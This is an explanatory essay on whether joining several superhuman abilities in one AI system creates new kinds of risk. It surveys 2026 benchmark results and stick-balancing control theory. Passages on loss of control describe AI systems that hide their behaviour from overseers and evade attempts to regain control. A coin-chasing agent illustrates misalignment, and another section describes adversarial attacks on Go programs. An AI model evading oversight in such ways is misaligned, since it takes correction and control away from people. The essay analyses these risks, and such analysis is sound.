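# Does combining narrow superhuman abilities in one AI system create new kinds of risk?

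## What does the argument say?

Machines have long done some things better than people, such as lifting, calculating and playing chess. The argument is that combining several such abilities in one artificial intelligence (AI) system that can choose how to use them would create a new kind of danger, and that people would then struggle to keep the system within limits.

The intuition comes from tools such as cranes and chess programs. A crane is stronger than any person and a chess program plays better than any person, yet nobody fears either as a rival. The crane cannot work out where a load should go, and the program cannot move a physical piece. People also decide how to use them. A site manager hires the crane, a player opens the program, and either person can stop at any moment. Cranes do kill people, but usually because of overloading or high wind, and builders have long practice in guarding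 against both.

AISafety.info, a website that explains AI risk to newcomers, starts from a similar contrast. Bulldozers are stronger than people and aeroplanes are faster, and it argues that there are good reasons to expect machines to eventually exceed people at general problem-solving too. The site lists advantages that software could have over brains: software can run on a warehouse full of hardware, its signals can travel millions of times faster, and it can be copied as easily as a file. Much of the argument depends on the step from narrow abilities to general problem-solving, because a good enough problem-solver could also work out how to use machines like bulldozers.

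### Narrow and general systems, tools and agents

A narrow system performs one task or a small family of tasks and cannot apply its skill elsewhere. The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) give two examples in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. A self-driving car could not submit a valid chess move even with a chessboard in clear view of its camera, and the best chess program could not find its way to city hall. Bostrom and Yudkowsky once described all the AI that then equalled or beat people as narrow in this sense, because its makers had deliberately programmed it to be competent in a single area.

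That description no longer covers the field. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, including some it wasn't specifically trained for. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts language models and image generators as general-purpose. It also includes programs that predict the structure of many classes of molecule, since researchers can adapt them to a variety of tasks. This last example suggests that the border between narrow and general is blurred. Chilson and Schwitzgebel deny that there is a sharp break and treat breadth as a matter of degree.

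Breadth also affects what people can know about a system in advance. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) distinguishes between a system's scope (where it works), its behaviour (the kinds of things it does) and its results. A top chess program makes moves that no person could predict, but it will only play chess. Aguirre points out that all three can be unpredictable with general-purpose AI.

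The argument so far leaves open whether the system is a tool or an agent. A tool supplies information or force, and its user decides what to do next. An agent takes a series of actions towards a goal, observing the results as it goes. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) adds that an agent can make plans and delegate tasks to other agents, with little or no human oversight. Autonomy is the degree to which a system acts without human instruction or approval. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) grades autonomy from 0, where the system can act only as a person dictates, to 5, where it performs every task without oversight. At level 3, the system does most of the work alone but still needs a person's input for critical decisions.

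They grade three other properties in the same way. Generality is the range of tasks. Goal complexity is, roughly, how many subgoals a system can balance and put in order. Efficacy is the effect a system can have on its surroundings, and it depends partly on whether those surroundings are a simulation, a set of people who act on the system's output, or the physical world. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel applied the four scales to systems that are now old but still make the point:

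| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (plays the board game Go) | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 (chat only) | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (with tools) | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The scores are Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's judgements, and other raters might score some properties differently. Still, a system can clearly score high on some properties and low on others. The Waymo car is the most independent of the four and has the largest physical effect, but it only drives. The two language models have the same breadth, but Claude scores higher on everything else because it reasons better and can operate a computer. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel stress that a system's profile can change even when the underlying model stays the same. Much depends on the harness, the software that gives a language model tools,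 memory and the means to call other models, so the same model can be a tool in one harness and an agent in another.

### Strength, speed, prediction and control

The things machines do better than people fall roughly under four abilities. Strength is how much physical force or how many resources a system can apply, including money and computing power. Speed is how quickly a system reacts, such as how soon an autopilot responds to a gust, rather than how fast it travels. Prediction is how well a system foresees results, including those of its own actions. Control is how well it corrects its actions to reach a target.

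Prediction and control are different abilities, though they are easy to confuse. A weather service can predict a storm but cannot stop it. A simple thermostat keeps a room warm without predicting anything, even when somebody opens a window. It repeatedly measures the temperature, compares it with the setting and switches the heating on or off.

"Control" has a second use in this field, which can cause confusion. The Singapore Consensus, by Bengio and colleagues, explains that in engineering the word usually means managing a system's behaviour to get a desired outcome despite disturbances. It then applies the word to people who monitor AI systems and intervene when something goes wrong. The feedback process is the same, but people make the corrections and the AI is the system being corrected. Here "control" will mean a system's power over its surroundings, and "containment" will mean keeping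 a system's effects within limits that people have set and being able to stop the system.

The four abilities don't include generality and autonomy because those affect how a system can use its abilities. Generality lets a system apply an ability to a new task, and autonomy lets it do so without asking. In this argument, a combined system is one that can use several superhuman abilities for one goal without a person connecting them. "Superhuman" means better than the best people at a stated task under stated conditions.

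### The premises

The argument has six premises:

1. Machines exceed people at many separate abilities. A machine can meet this condition and still fail at things a child can do.
2. Engineers can join these abilities in one system, either by training one model that has them all or by connecting separate programs. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whom Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote, predicted in 2005 that narrow AI would grow less narrow partly because engineers would combine several methods in intricate designs.
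3. Joined, the abilities achieve what none achieves alone. Mere addition does not count. Bolt a chess computer to a crane and the result lifts loads and plays chess.
4. Today's safety depends partly on the separation of these abilities and on the people who connect them. Someone who carries a result from one machine to the next can notice a mistake, refuse, or simply go home for the night.
5. A combined system would be hard to contain.
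6. It might act to harmful ends, because of its own goals or because of what its users want.

The conclusion is that combining the abilities in one system creates new kinds of risk, rather than more of a familiar risk. A risk is new in this sense if none of the abilities poses it to any degree on its own.

A reader could accept premises 1 to 3 without alarm, since they imply only a very capable machine. The alarm depends on the claims about containment and harmful ends together. People already handle problems like a machine that does harm but stops when told, and fewer people would worry about an unstoppable machine that did only what everyone wants, though some would. The premise about separation supports the claim that the risk is new. If keeping abilities in separate machines does not help keep people safe today, then combining them removes no protection, and the case for a new kind of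 risk is much weaker.

The *International AI Safety Report* has a similar structure in its discussion of "loss of control", its term for AI systems operating outside anyone's control when regaining it would be impossible or extremely costly. Bengio and colleagues name three conditions: sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment that gives the system access and opportunity. Their view of capabilities is close to premise 3. They say a system could undermine the measures meant to restrain it if it combined the abilities to hide its behaviour from overseers, plan and act in complex settings, and evade attempts to regain control. They add that experts disagree about which combination would be needed, and at what level.

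Their account of propensity matches premise 6. A person might design or instruct a system to escape control, or the system might be misaligned, meaning that it tends to behave in ways that conflict with what its developers, users or society intend. Misalignment can arise without anyone wanting it. In one experiment they describe, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

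The argument also depends on deployment, which is not stated in the six premises. A combined system needs actuators, which are things it can act through, such as a motor, a bank transfer or a message to a person. How much the system could do with the actuators it is likely to have is a separate question from how capable it is.

### Two published versions

The philosopher Nick Bostrom contrasted narrow and general machines in a passage of his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote. He noted that bats interpret sonar better than people do, calculators beat people at arithmetic and chess programs beat them at chess. But he wrote that "additional profound issues" arise only with the prospect of machines that have "enough general intelligence to substitute for humans across the board".

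The word "only" makes this a claim about kind, since on Bostrom's view no number of better calculators would raise the same issues. The word "substitute" matters because a machine that can replace people everywhere can also replace the person premise 4 relies on to carry results between the calculator and the crane. A 1965 argument by the mathematician I. J. Good gives a possible example of such an issue. Good observed that designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at all such activities could design still better machines. He expected this to lead to an "intelligence explosion", which no chess program could start, however strong.

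Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote the passage to dispute the idea behind it, that there is a single scale of intelligence on which machines climb past people. They expect AI to go on mixing superhuman skill with surprising failures. They also report the philosopher Susan Schneider's warning that people who wait for a machine that acts just like them, as the sign that superintelligence is near, may be caught off guard. If that is right, a combined system might matter long before it could replace a person at every task, and Bostrom's threshold is higher than the argument needs.

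In Aguirre's version, the most acute risks come from systems that combine high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks), a combination that Aguirre called "currently unique to humans" in March 2025. The risk looks more manageable when one of these properties is missing. A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow, a limited personal assistant may be general and autonomous but not very capable, and a highly capable general model that only answers questions is not autonomous. Aguirre wants the law to treat such systems more lightly than those with all three properties, but does not call them safe. Aguirre compares them to a chainsaw, which can do terrible damage in the wrong hands, and compares systems with all three properties to a pet tiger, which can do such damage on its own.

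Aguirre concedes that the three properties are hard to keep separate, because pushing one very far tends to raise the others. In particular, it may be easy to turn a very capable general model into an autonomous one. But Aguirre recommends building composite systems, in which AI components and ordinary software work together in ways that people can monitor. Only the whole system would be both highly general and highly capable. On this view, combining abilities becomes dangerous when the combined system can operate without the people who were overseeing it.

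Neither version treats strength as a separate factor. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's efficacy scale comes closest, but they illustrate it by contrasting a financial program that can only recommend trades with one that can carry out trades worth millions of dollars, and the two programs could be equally clever.

### What "qualitatively new" could mean

People who call the risk qualitatively new may mean that the combined system can do something none of its parts could do at all, as with Good's machine that designs its successor. This reading is the most straightforward to test, at least in principle, by giving the parts the same task separately and together and comparing the results.

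They may instead mean a new kind of failure, in which every part works as designed but the whole system fails. Suppose a firm connects a good forecaster of share prices to a very fast trading program. The forecaster learned from markets in which it did not trade. Once the trading program places large orders within a fraction of a second of each forecast, those orders move prices and the forecasts become less accurate. An engineer who inspected either program alone would find no fault in it. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel have a similar problem in mind when they warn that general-purpose agents may spread risks across the boundaries between systems.

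Or they may mean that an existing safeguard stops working. For example, a bank may require a clerk to approve every large payment. A program that can send thousands of small payments a minute avoids that check, using only abilities the bank already knew about. Most of the loss-of-control risks that Aguirre and the *International AI Safety Report* describe are of this kind, because the safeguard that would fail is people's ability to notice a problem and step in. Bostrom's sentence fits any of the three readings.

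How much the argument has to prove depends on which reading we choose. In the bank example, the payment program's speed alone already threatened the clerk's rule before anyone combined the program with anything else. Someone could therefore agree that combined systems will defeat many safeguards and still deny that this is a new kind of risk.

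## At what are machines already better than people?

Premise 1 is uncontroversial for cranes and calculators. The argument also depends on machines exceeding people at harder tasks, such as reacting to a changing scene, predicting events and solving problems that experts have failed to solve. Machines did well at all of these in 2026, though some of the tests favored them.

### Running

In August 2026 Tiangong Ultra, a humanoid robot built in Beijing, won the 100 metres final at the World Humanoid Robot Games in 8.64 seconds, after running 8.86 in the semifinal and 9.39 earlier in the games. Usain Bolt's human record is 9.58. Trains have been faster than people for a long time, so the robot's speed is interesting mainly because it runs on legs.

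The robot ran differently from Bolt, according to the sports scientists interviewed for AsiaOne's *China's record robotic strides show the limits of human speed* (2026). Bolt left the blocks 0.146 seconds after the gun. The robot starts upright, and in its first record run it stood still for almost a second. Iain Hunter, a scientist with USA Track and Field, estimated that Bolt would have reached the five-metre mark almost two seconds ahead. The robot caught up by taking more than 50 short, very quick steps to Bolt's 41. It also held its top speed to the end, while even the best sprinters tire over the last 20 metres.

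*A Beijing track robot crossed the 100 meter line in 8.86 seconds* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the robot then hit a padded wall, as it had in the semifinal. Its control system corrected its balance dozens of times a second, and satellite positioning and laser scanners kept it on course, but it could not brake safely from a sprint. Parunchaya Jamkrajang, a sports scientist at Mahidol University, told AsiaOne that nobody has yet seen a robot notice an obstacle at that pace, decide to avoid it and slow down.

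Running on an empty track of known length is a task that suits a machine. Roboticists consider folding laundry far harder, according to *A humanoid robot just beat Usain Bolt's 100m record* (Popa, 2026). Live Science's *Faster than Usain Bolt?* notes that the robots ran under their own rules, so their times do not replace human records. Their progress has been quick. The winning robot in the 400 metres at the 2025 games took 88 seconds, about twice the human record of 43, and a year later a Tiangong robot ran the distance in 38.15 seconds.

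### Table tennis

Ace, a table tennis robot made by the research company Sony AI, is a better test of fast control because it faces an opponent. The ball can travel at more than 20 metres a second and spin more than 160 times a second. Sony AI's *Outplaying Elite Table Tennis Players* describes nine cameras that locate the ball in three dimensions 200 times a second, and three sensors that measure its spin by registering only changes in brightness. A program trained by trial and error in simulation then adjusts the swing up to 1,000 times a second while the arm is moving.

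Sensing took 10.2 milliseconds in the version of Ace that Sony AI described in *Nature* in April 2026. The company has since cut the time needed to detect the ball to 8.5 milliseconds. A ball moving at 20 metres a second travels 17 centimetres in that time. In the time Bolt took to react to the starting gun, it would travel 2.9 metres, more than the length of the table. The comparison favours Ace, because its figure excludes the time the arm needs to move and because good players gain time by reading an opponent's body before the ball is struck.

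Robohub's *Sony AI table tennis robot outplays elite human players* (2026) reports that in the April 2025 matches described in *Nature*, Ace won three of five against elite players but could not outplay the two professionals it faced. Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) reports that between February and April 2026, Ace played eight current or recently ranked professionals and beat seven of them at least once. They included Miyuu Kihara, then 26th in the world in women's singles, and Miu Hirano, a former world number 5. All the matches followed official rules, and the last four sessions had outside umpires.

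Ace never beat Ono, whose best ranking among men was only 296th, and it won a third of its matches against another man, Ryuzaki. Hirano thought that Ace could rank in the top ten among women but only around 50th among men, because men with better serves or more power could break through its defence. Sony AI's measurements partly fit this explanation. Ace hits the ball about as fast as the professionals do but cannot produce their heaviest spin.

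The best men would probably beat Ace, so it is not superhuman at table tennis as a whole, though it may be at parts of the game, such as locating the ball. It also had the advantage of surprise, because all eight professionals were new to it when they first played. Hirano found it hard to play partly because it showed no emotion that she could exploit. A professional who had practised against Ace for a month might find other weaknesses.

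Ace already combines perception, prediction and control, but only within one game. At professional pace, a robot that waited for the bounce would have too little time to get into position, so Sony AI changed the training to reward Ace for moving early towards where it would hit the ball. During a rally, one part of the software chooses among nine kinds of shot (three directions, each with three kinds of spin) and another carries out the stroke, with no person acting as a link between them.

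### Forecasting

Elections, wars and interest rates are harder to predict than where a ball will land, which is a problem of physics over a fraction of a second. The usual human standard for these harder forecasts is superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. ForecastBench is a continuing test that compares AI systems with them. Its scoring builds on the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the result. A forecast of 80% scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 if the event happens and 0.8² = 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25.

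The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, announced in July 2026 that AI models were probably level with superforecasters on the test (*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*). The top system, from Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models. When the institute tested for a difference in accuracy between this system and the superforecasters, the p-value was 0.41. If the two were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in the same direction, about 41% of the time, so the result is consistent with equality but does not prove it.

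ForecastBench takes some of its questions from data series such as share prices, where a machine can look up a lot of history. Others come from prediction markets and similar sites, and often concern one-off events. Cassi's system was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions from these sites.

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has a stake in the matter, replied in *Not So Fast*. Its main objection is that the human forecasts date from July 2024. The institute has to estimate statistically how those people would have done on later questions, and it accepts that the estimate becomes less reliable with time. The superforecasters also rarely updated their forecasts and worked largely alone, although trials have found that teams do better than individuals.

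Good Judgment also suspects copying of the current market price, which ForecastBench shows to entrants. An earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) tested the entrants that had enough settled market questions and found that 442 scored worse than the price they had been given. None reliably beat it after correction for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecaster median came closest, so on these questions neither the best machine nor the best people clearly improved on the market price.

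Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs a test that avoids the problem of old human forecasts. Ten professional forecasters and many bots answer the same questions during the same season, and the bots can't see the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus then combines the professionals' forecasts into one team forecast, and does the same for ten bots that did well on other questions. On yes-or-no questions, the team forecast is the median.

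The scoring is logarithmic. On a yes-or-no question, the bot team's head-to-head score is

100 × ln(*b* / *p*),

where *b* is the probability that the bots gave to what actually happened and *p* is the probability that the professionals gave to it. Zero means that the teams did equally well. If the bots gave 60% to the true outcome and the professionals gave 66%, the bots score about −9.5.

In the second quarter of 2025, the bot team averaged −20.03 points against the professionals, which is roughly like giving the correct outcome 49% when the professionals give it 60%. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the average was −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 in the summer. The summer gap is roughly like giving 59.8% instead of 60%, and it is far from statistically significant (p = 0.935), so the professionals' lead could easily be luck.

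Good Judgment had cited Metaculus's professional forecasters as leading bots "by a large margin", but this is no longer true when teams are compared. Individually, four of the ten professionals beat every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring. Adding more bots to the team did not help, since a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

AI now seems to predict events about as well as very good human forecasters on questions that resolve within a few months, but it is not yet superhuman. Some events may be inherently unpredictable far ahead, which would limit any forecaster.

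### Mathematics and physics

In mathematics, machines are clearly ahead of people at one task, solving well-defined open problems. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released results on 372 of them. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reviewed the collection a few days later. The release fully solved 63% of the problems and solved special cases of another 27%. For 42%, it included a complete proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. On average, each result took about three hours of the computing that ChatGPT Pro subscribers use, a rate that no mathematician matches across so many fields.

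The model also failed often. OpenAI gave it about 4,000 problems and released results on roughly one in eleven. It also withdrew three proofs within days and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal at the frontier of mathematics.

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's internal Claude models. This conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers had been open since 1859. A few years earlier, people were mocking the leading models because they could not reliably multiply. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) calls AI superhuman at finding solutions to open problems.

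It is less clear how much such an ability matters for risk, because a proof can be valuable without giving its author any immediate power over the world. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results. One of them is a slightly faster method for the Fourier transform, a standard tool for analysing signals, and he does not expect anyone to deploy it soon (Aaronson 2026, *The Mathocalypse*). But he has no doubt that people who understood the new ideas would find practical uses for some of them.

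*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished physics problems from specialists in fields from fluid flow to black holes. A typical problem would take a leading expert about a day or less, and physicists in neighbouring fields much longer. The answers were hard-to-guess numbers. GPT-6 Astra, with a harness that let it search the web and write programs, got 49 of the 50 right at an average cost of under $3. Chandra and colleagues first marked several of those 49 wrong, but the experts rechecked their own solutions and found that the model was right.

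Without web access, Astra still solved 46. It wrongly dismissed two problems as impossible, but its score suggests that it had memorised much of the physics literature. Other models did less well. With web access, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46, Gemini 3.8 Flash 34, and two models with openly available weights solved 27 and 21. Some of their mistakes would have been obvious to an expert. For example, two models applied formulas for a five-dimensional space unchanged to a four-dimensional problem.

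Chandra and colleagues ran each agent only once per condition and marked only the final answers. Scores were lower on a stricter test, *PHYRD*, in which Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked five models to derive published results and marked the steps as well. The models completed between 49% and 68% of the derivations. On problems with altered theoretical conditions, which they had to attempt without outside material, they scored between 19% and 74%. Even with tools, the models still made conceptual errors and left out arguments. The two sets of results do not contradict each other, because the tests used different problems and mostly different measures of success. However, a right answer is weaker evidence of understanding than a sound derivation.

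Both tests also began after a person had done an important part of the work. In physics, someone first has to choose a worthwhile question and turn it into a calculation. Chandra and colleagues say current agents are poor at this. In their experience, agents don't readily switch to a simpler problem when the original is too hard, and the new problems they propose tend to dwell on uninteresting details. The researchers cannot quantify these impressions, and others may have had different experiences.

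For the argument about combined systems, the most important fact about these results may be that they came from general-purpose models. In an announcement quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, OpenAI said that an internal version of Astra had produced ten earlier results in mathematics. OpenAI described Astra as its next major model, a general-purpose product. Chandra and colleagues tested the released model on physics. Forecasting bots also rely on general-purpose models. The best of Metaculus's own bots in spring 2026 was GPT-5.1 with a news search attached.

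One model therefore now has several abilities at or above the level of the best people, and nobody had to connect separate machines to achieve this. Physical abilities are still divided among separate robots. For example, Tiangong Ultra can't play table tennis, and Ace can't move away from the table.

### Uneven and brittle skill

Chilson and Schwitzgebel object to a single scale of intelligence partly on grounds of measurement. Suppose someone divided thinking into kinds of task, weighted each kind, tested a system on all of them and added up the results. The total would depend on the weights, and another equally reasonable set could produce a very different ranking. People are not a neutral standard either. Human vision is remarkable, but few people could work out a hundred digits of pi in their heads.

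Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that a silly mistake on a test does not show that a system lacks outstanding general ability, and that a brilliant result in one area does not show that it is good at anything else. In people, a high IQ score may go together with other mental skills, but that pattern may not hold for machines.

This is persuasive when comparing Ace with Astra. Among language models, though, abilities seem to rise together to some extent. The forecaster Robert de Neufville, who works with a company that makes forecasting bots, had doubted that such models could match skilled people, partly because they seemed poor at producing new ideas near the limits of human knowledge. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he explains that he changed his mind after they began to solve important open problems in mathematics and to compete with leading forecasters. A single scale could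 be a fair guide to which language model will do better next year, even if it is wrong in principle.

A machine can also fail at a task in which it is usually superhuman, most clearly in the board game Go. For *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, first released in 2022, Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The program played KataGo repeatedly and learned from what worked. It eventually won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although human amateurs could beat it.

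The attacker's most effective trick is to let KataGo form a ring of stones around a small group, then surround the ring. KataGo fails to detect the danger until it is too late to save the ring. A strong human player learned the method and used it to beat KataGo without a computer's help. The attack also worked against other leading programs.

Defences have only partly helped. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng and colleagues tried training a program on positions that contained the trap, putting it through repeated rounds of attack and defence, and replacing its type of neural network. Some of these measures stopped known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat every defended program. Most of the reliable attacks were new versions of the same ring.

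The attackers had an unusual advantage, since they could play as many games as they liked against a program that did not learn from its defeats. Against ordinary opponents, KataGo remained far stronger than any person. Still, Go should be one of the easiest places to remove such weaknesses, because its rules are fixed, its board is small, and programs can practise it endlessly. Superhuman average performance is weak evidence of how a machine will perform in the worst case, and machines that work among people will sometimes meet someone who is trying to make them fail.

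On this evidence, premise 1 is true, but of fewer abilities than headlines suggest. Machines meet the definition of superhuman in sprinting, ordinary play at Go, and solving well-posed problems in mathematics and physics, but not yet in forecasting or table tennis.

| Ability | Best current result | Test conditions | Missing abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running | 100 metres in 8.64 seconds, against 9.58 for Bolt | Clear, known track; rules for robots | Starting promptly, braking safely, avoiding obstacles |
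| Table tennis | Wins over seven of eight professionals | Official rules; opponents new to Ace | The heaviest spin; consistent wins against ranked men |
| Forecasting | 0.26 points behind a team of professionals, a gap that could be chance | Same questions, same season; teams of ten | A clear lead over the best people or over market prices |
| Mathematics | Riemann hypothesis proved; results on 372 open problems in one release | Well-defined problems; one person worked with the models on the Riemann hypothesis | Solutions to most of the 4,000 problems posed |
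| Physics calculations | 49 of 50 correct | Unpublished problems with checkable answers; web and programming tools | Choosing good questions, changing direction |
| Go | Far stronger than any person in ordinary play | Fixed rules, complete information | Reliable defence against opponents trained to exploit it |

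## When do two abilities together achieve more than each adds alone?

Premise 3 is that combined abilities achieve what none achieves alone. Whether this is true of two given abilities can depend on the task, as the example of balancing a short rod on its end shows.

### Complements and substitutes

Suppose a safe has two locks with different keys, so that only someone with both keys can open it. A spare copy of one key adds nothing unless somebody loses the original.

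Two abilities are complementary if the gain from having both exceeds the sum of the gains from each:

V(A and B) − V(neither) > [V(A) − V(neither)] + [V(B) − V(neither)],

where V is how well a system does at a stated task. Rearranging gives V(A and B) − V(B) > V(A) − V(neither), which means that ability A is worth more when B is already present. If the inequality runs the other way, A and B are substitutes, and whichever arrives later adds little. If the two sides are equal, the gains simply add up, as with the chess computer bolted to a crane.

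The definition refers to a task because whether two abilities are complementary depends on the task. The two keys complement each other for opening the safe but don't help with any other task.

### Balancing a short rod

A controller can keep a uniform 10 cm rod upright by moving its base from side to side. An upright rod falls faster the further it leans, whereas a hanging rod swings back when disturbed. Short rods are harder to balance than long ones, as anyone can check with an extendable pointer.

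Kovacs, Milton and Insperger (2019), in *Virtual stick balancing*, give the equation of motion for such a rod. For small tilts it becomes

θ″ = λ²θ − *c*, with λ = √(3*g*/2*L*).

Here θ is the tilt in radians, θ″ is its acceleration, *g* is gravity (9.81 m/s²), *L* is the rod's length and *c* is the correction the controller produces by moving the base. The correction can act in either direction, up to a maximum size *u*. For a 10 cm rod, λ is about 12.1 per second, so once the rod is falling, its tilt doubles about every 57 milliseconds.

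The rod's motion is a mixture of a part that dies away and a part that grows. Only the growing part, or unstable mode, matters for survival. It is

z = θ + θ′/λ,

where θ′ is the speed at which the rod is tipping. The speed belongs in the formula because a rod that is upright but moving is already on its way down. Differentiating z and substituting the equation of motion gives

z′ = λz − *c*/λ.

Even at full correction (*c* = *u*), *z* shrinks only if it is smaller than *u*/λ². Above that value, the rod falls faster than the controller can push it back.

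Now add a reaction delay of τ seconds. Something tips the rod to an angle θ₀ and leaves it momentarily still, so z starts at θ₀. The controller does nothing until τ seconds have passed, and by then z has grown to θ₀e^(λτ). The controller can still save the rod only if this is less than *u*/λ², so the largest recoverable tilt is

θ_max = (*u*/λ²) e^(−λτ).

A weak, slow controller might have *u* = 3 rad/s² and τ = 0.2 s. Doubling its strength raises *u* to 6 rad/s², and making it fast cuts τ to 0.02 s.

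| Controller | Largest recoverable tilt | 0.15° push | 0.5° push | 1° push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak and slow | 0.10° | Falls | Falls | Falls |
| Strong and slow | 0.21° | Recovers | Falls | Falls |
| Weak and fast | 0.92° | Recovers | Recovers | Falls |
| Strong and fast | 1.83° | Recovers | Recovers | Recovers |

Extra strength adds about 0.10° to the slow controller and 0.92° to the fast one. Extra speed adds 0.81° to the weak controller. Together they add 1.73°, nearly twice the sum of their separate gains, so strength and speed are complementary here. Their effects multiply because strength sets how large a fall the controller can reverse, and the delay before the controller starts reduces that limit by a fixed fraction.

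The numbers are illustrative and do not describe a real machine. A correction of 3 rad/s² corresponds to accelerating the base at 0.2 m/s², a fiftieth of gravity, and a human hand can accelerate much faster than that. The formula also assumes that the base has unlimited room to move, and it leaves out sensor errors and the time real motors need to build up force. In *Performance prediction of unstable systems subjected to actuator constraints*, Herman and Franchek derived limits on the sudden disturbance that an unstable system can withstand. These limits depend on both the actuator's maximum output and how quickly that output can change.

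### How a smooth gain becomes a new ability

In the formula, the recoverable tilt rises gradually with strength and speed. But a controller either recovers from a 1° push or it doesn't, and in the table only the controller with both improvements recovers. An engineer who tested each improvement alone would see the rod fall both times and might reasonably conclude that neither was worth having.

With a 0.15° push, the same two improvements are substitutes. Either is enough, so adding the other doesn't help. With a 0.5° push, speed accounts for the whole gain. Premise 3 can therefore be true of strength and speed at one difficulty and false at another, even with the same controllers.

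The 1° result also depends on how large the improvements are. The weak controller would recover from that push without extra strength if its delay fell to about 12 milliseconds, and the slow one would recover with nearly ten times its original strength. But the weak controller can never recover from a push of more than 1.17°, even with no delay, so extra speed alone would not be enough for a 1.5° push. When a combined system passes a test that its parts fail, a larger improvement in one ability might also have been enough to pass.

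Complementarity also depends on the units used to measure performance. Doubling strength doubles the recoverable tilt whether the controller is fast or slow. But if performance is measured by the logarithm of the tilt, the two gains add up and the extra gain from combining them disappears. A claim that two abilities "multiply" therefore means little until somebody says what is being measured and why it matters. Whether the rod falls is a good measure for the person holding it, but the right measure for AI systems is often less obvious, and a rising test score could make a combination look more or less impressive than it is.

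### Where prediction enters

The derivation assumed that the controller had exact information about the rod's state at the moment the correction took effect. In practice, a controller with a delay of τ seconds acts on an observation that is τ seconds old by then, so it must predict the rod's state at that moment.

A controller that receives observations late can estimate the current state by starting from the last observation and adding the effect of every correction issued since. *Pole balancing on the fingertip* models human balancing this way, with a controller that combines the delayed tilt and speed with a weighted sum of the forces it applied during the delay.

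A controller that responds only to the delayed tilt and speed, without predicting, can't balance a rod below a certain length. Kovacs and colleagues give this length as ¾*g*τ², where τ is the delay, or about 29 cm for a delay of 0.2 seconds. To balance a 10 cm rod, the controller would need a delay below about 0.117 seconds. With a 0.2-second delay and no prediction, extra strength doesn't help, because pushing harder based on old information makes the rod swing further each time.

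With a delay of 0.02 seconds, however, the shortest rod a controller can balance without prediction is only 3 mm long, so a 10 cm rod doesn't require prediction. Prediction and fast reactions are therefore partly substitutes, though each makes strength more useful. You can't tell from a list of superhuman abilities which ones will reinforce each other. Ace, the table tennis robot, needed both quick sensing and early movement.

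The experiment by Kovacs and colleagues fits the formula fairly well. They asked 27 people to balance a simulated stick on a screen by moving a computer mouse. They added delays of up to 0.3 seconds and found the shortest stick each person could keep up for 20 seconds. To measure each person's own reaction delay, they hid the stick for half a second and timed the first large correction after it returned, which came about 0.27 seconds later on average. The shortest stick's length grew roughly with the square of the total delay, and the fit was good for 21 of the 27 people.

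Everyone needed a longer stick than the formula requires. Kovacs and colleagues attribute this to errors in judging the stick's motion and in moving the mouse. In their model, with a delay of 0.3 seconds, a 10% error in how strongly a person responds to the tilt raises the shortest manageable length from about 0.7 metres to about 1.7 metres.

Prediction errors also grow, because the instability that enlarges the tilt enlarges any error in estimating it. For the 10 cm rod, an error grows by a factor of e^(λτ), or about 11, over 0.2 seconds. If the controller misjudges the unstable mode by 0.1°, its prediction will be off by 1.1°, which is nearly the most the weak controller can correct. Over 0.02 seconds, the factor is only 1.3. The same compounding limits forecasts of much larger systems.

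Better software can't remove this limit. Leong and Doyle (2016), in *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing*, prove that for a light rod, any controller that watches a point at least two-thirds of the way up amplifies sensor noise by at least e^(λτ) in the worst case. Watching a lower point makes the amplification worse. A better controller can get closer to the limit, but lowering the limit requires a shorter delay or a different rod.

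Leong and Doyle argue that delay limits human balancing more than muscle does. In their model, a 20 kg gym bar is no harder to balance than a light stick, although holding it up is tiring. They also suggest a test, which is to shake a hand in front of the face, then hold the hand still and shake the head at the same rate. The hand looks sharper in the second case. The same muscles turn the eyes both times, but a fast reflex drives them when the head moves, whereas following a moving hand depends on slower vision.

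### Chains of steps

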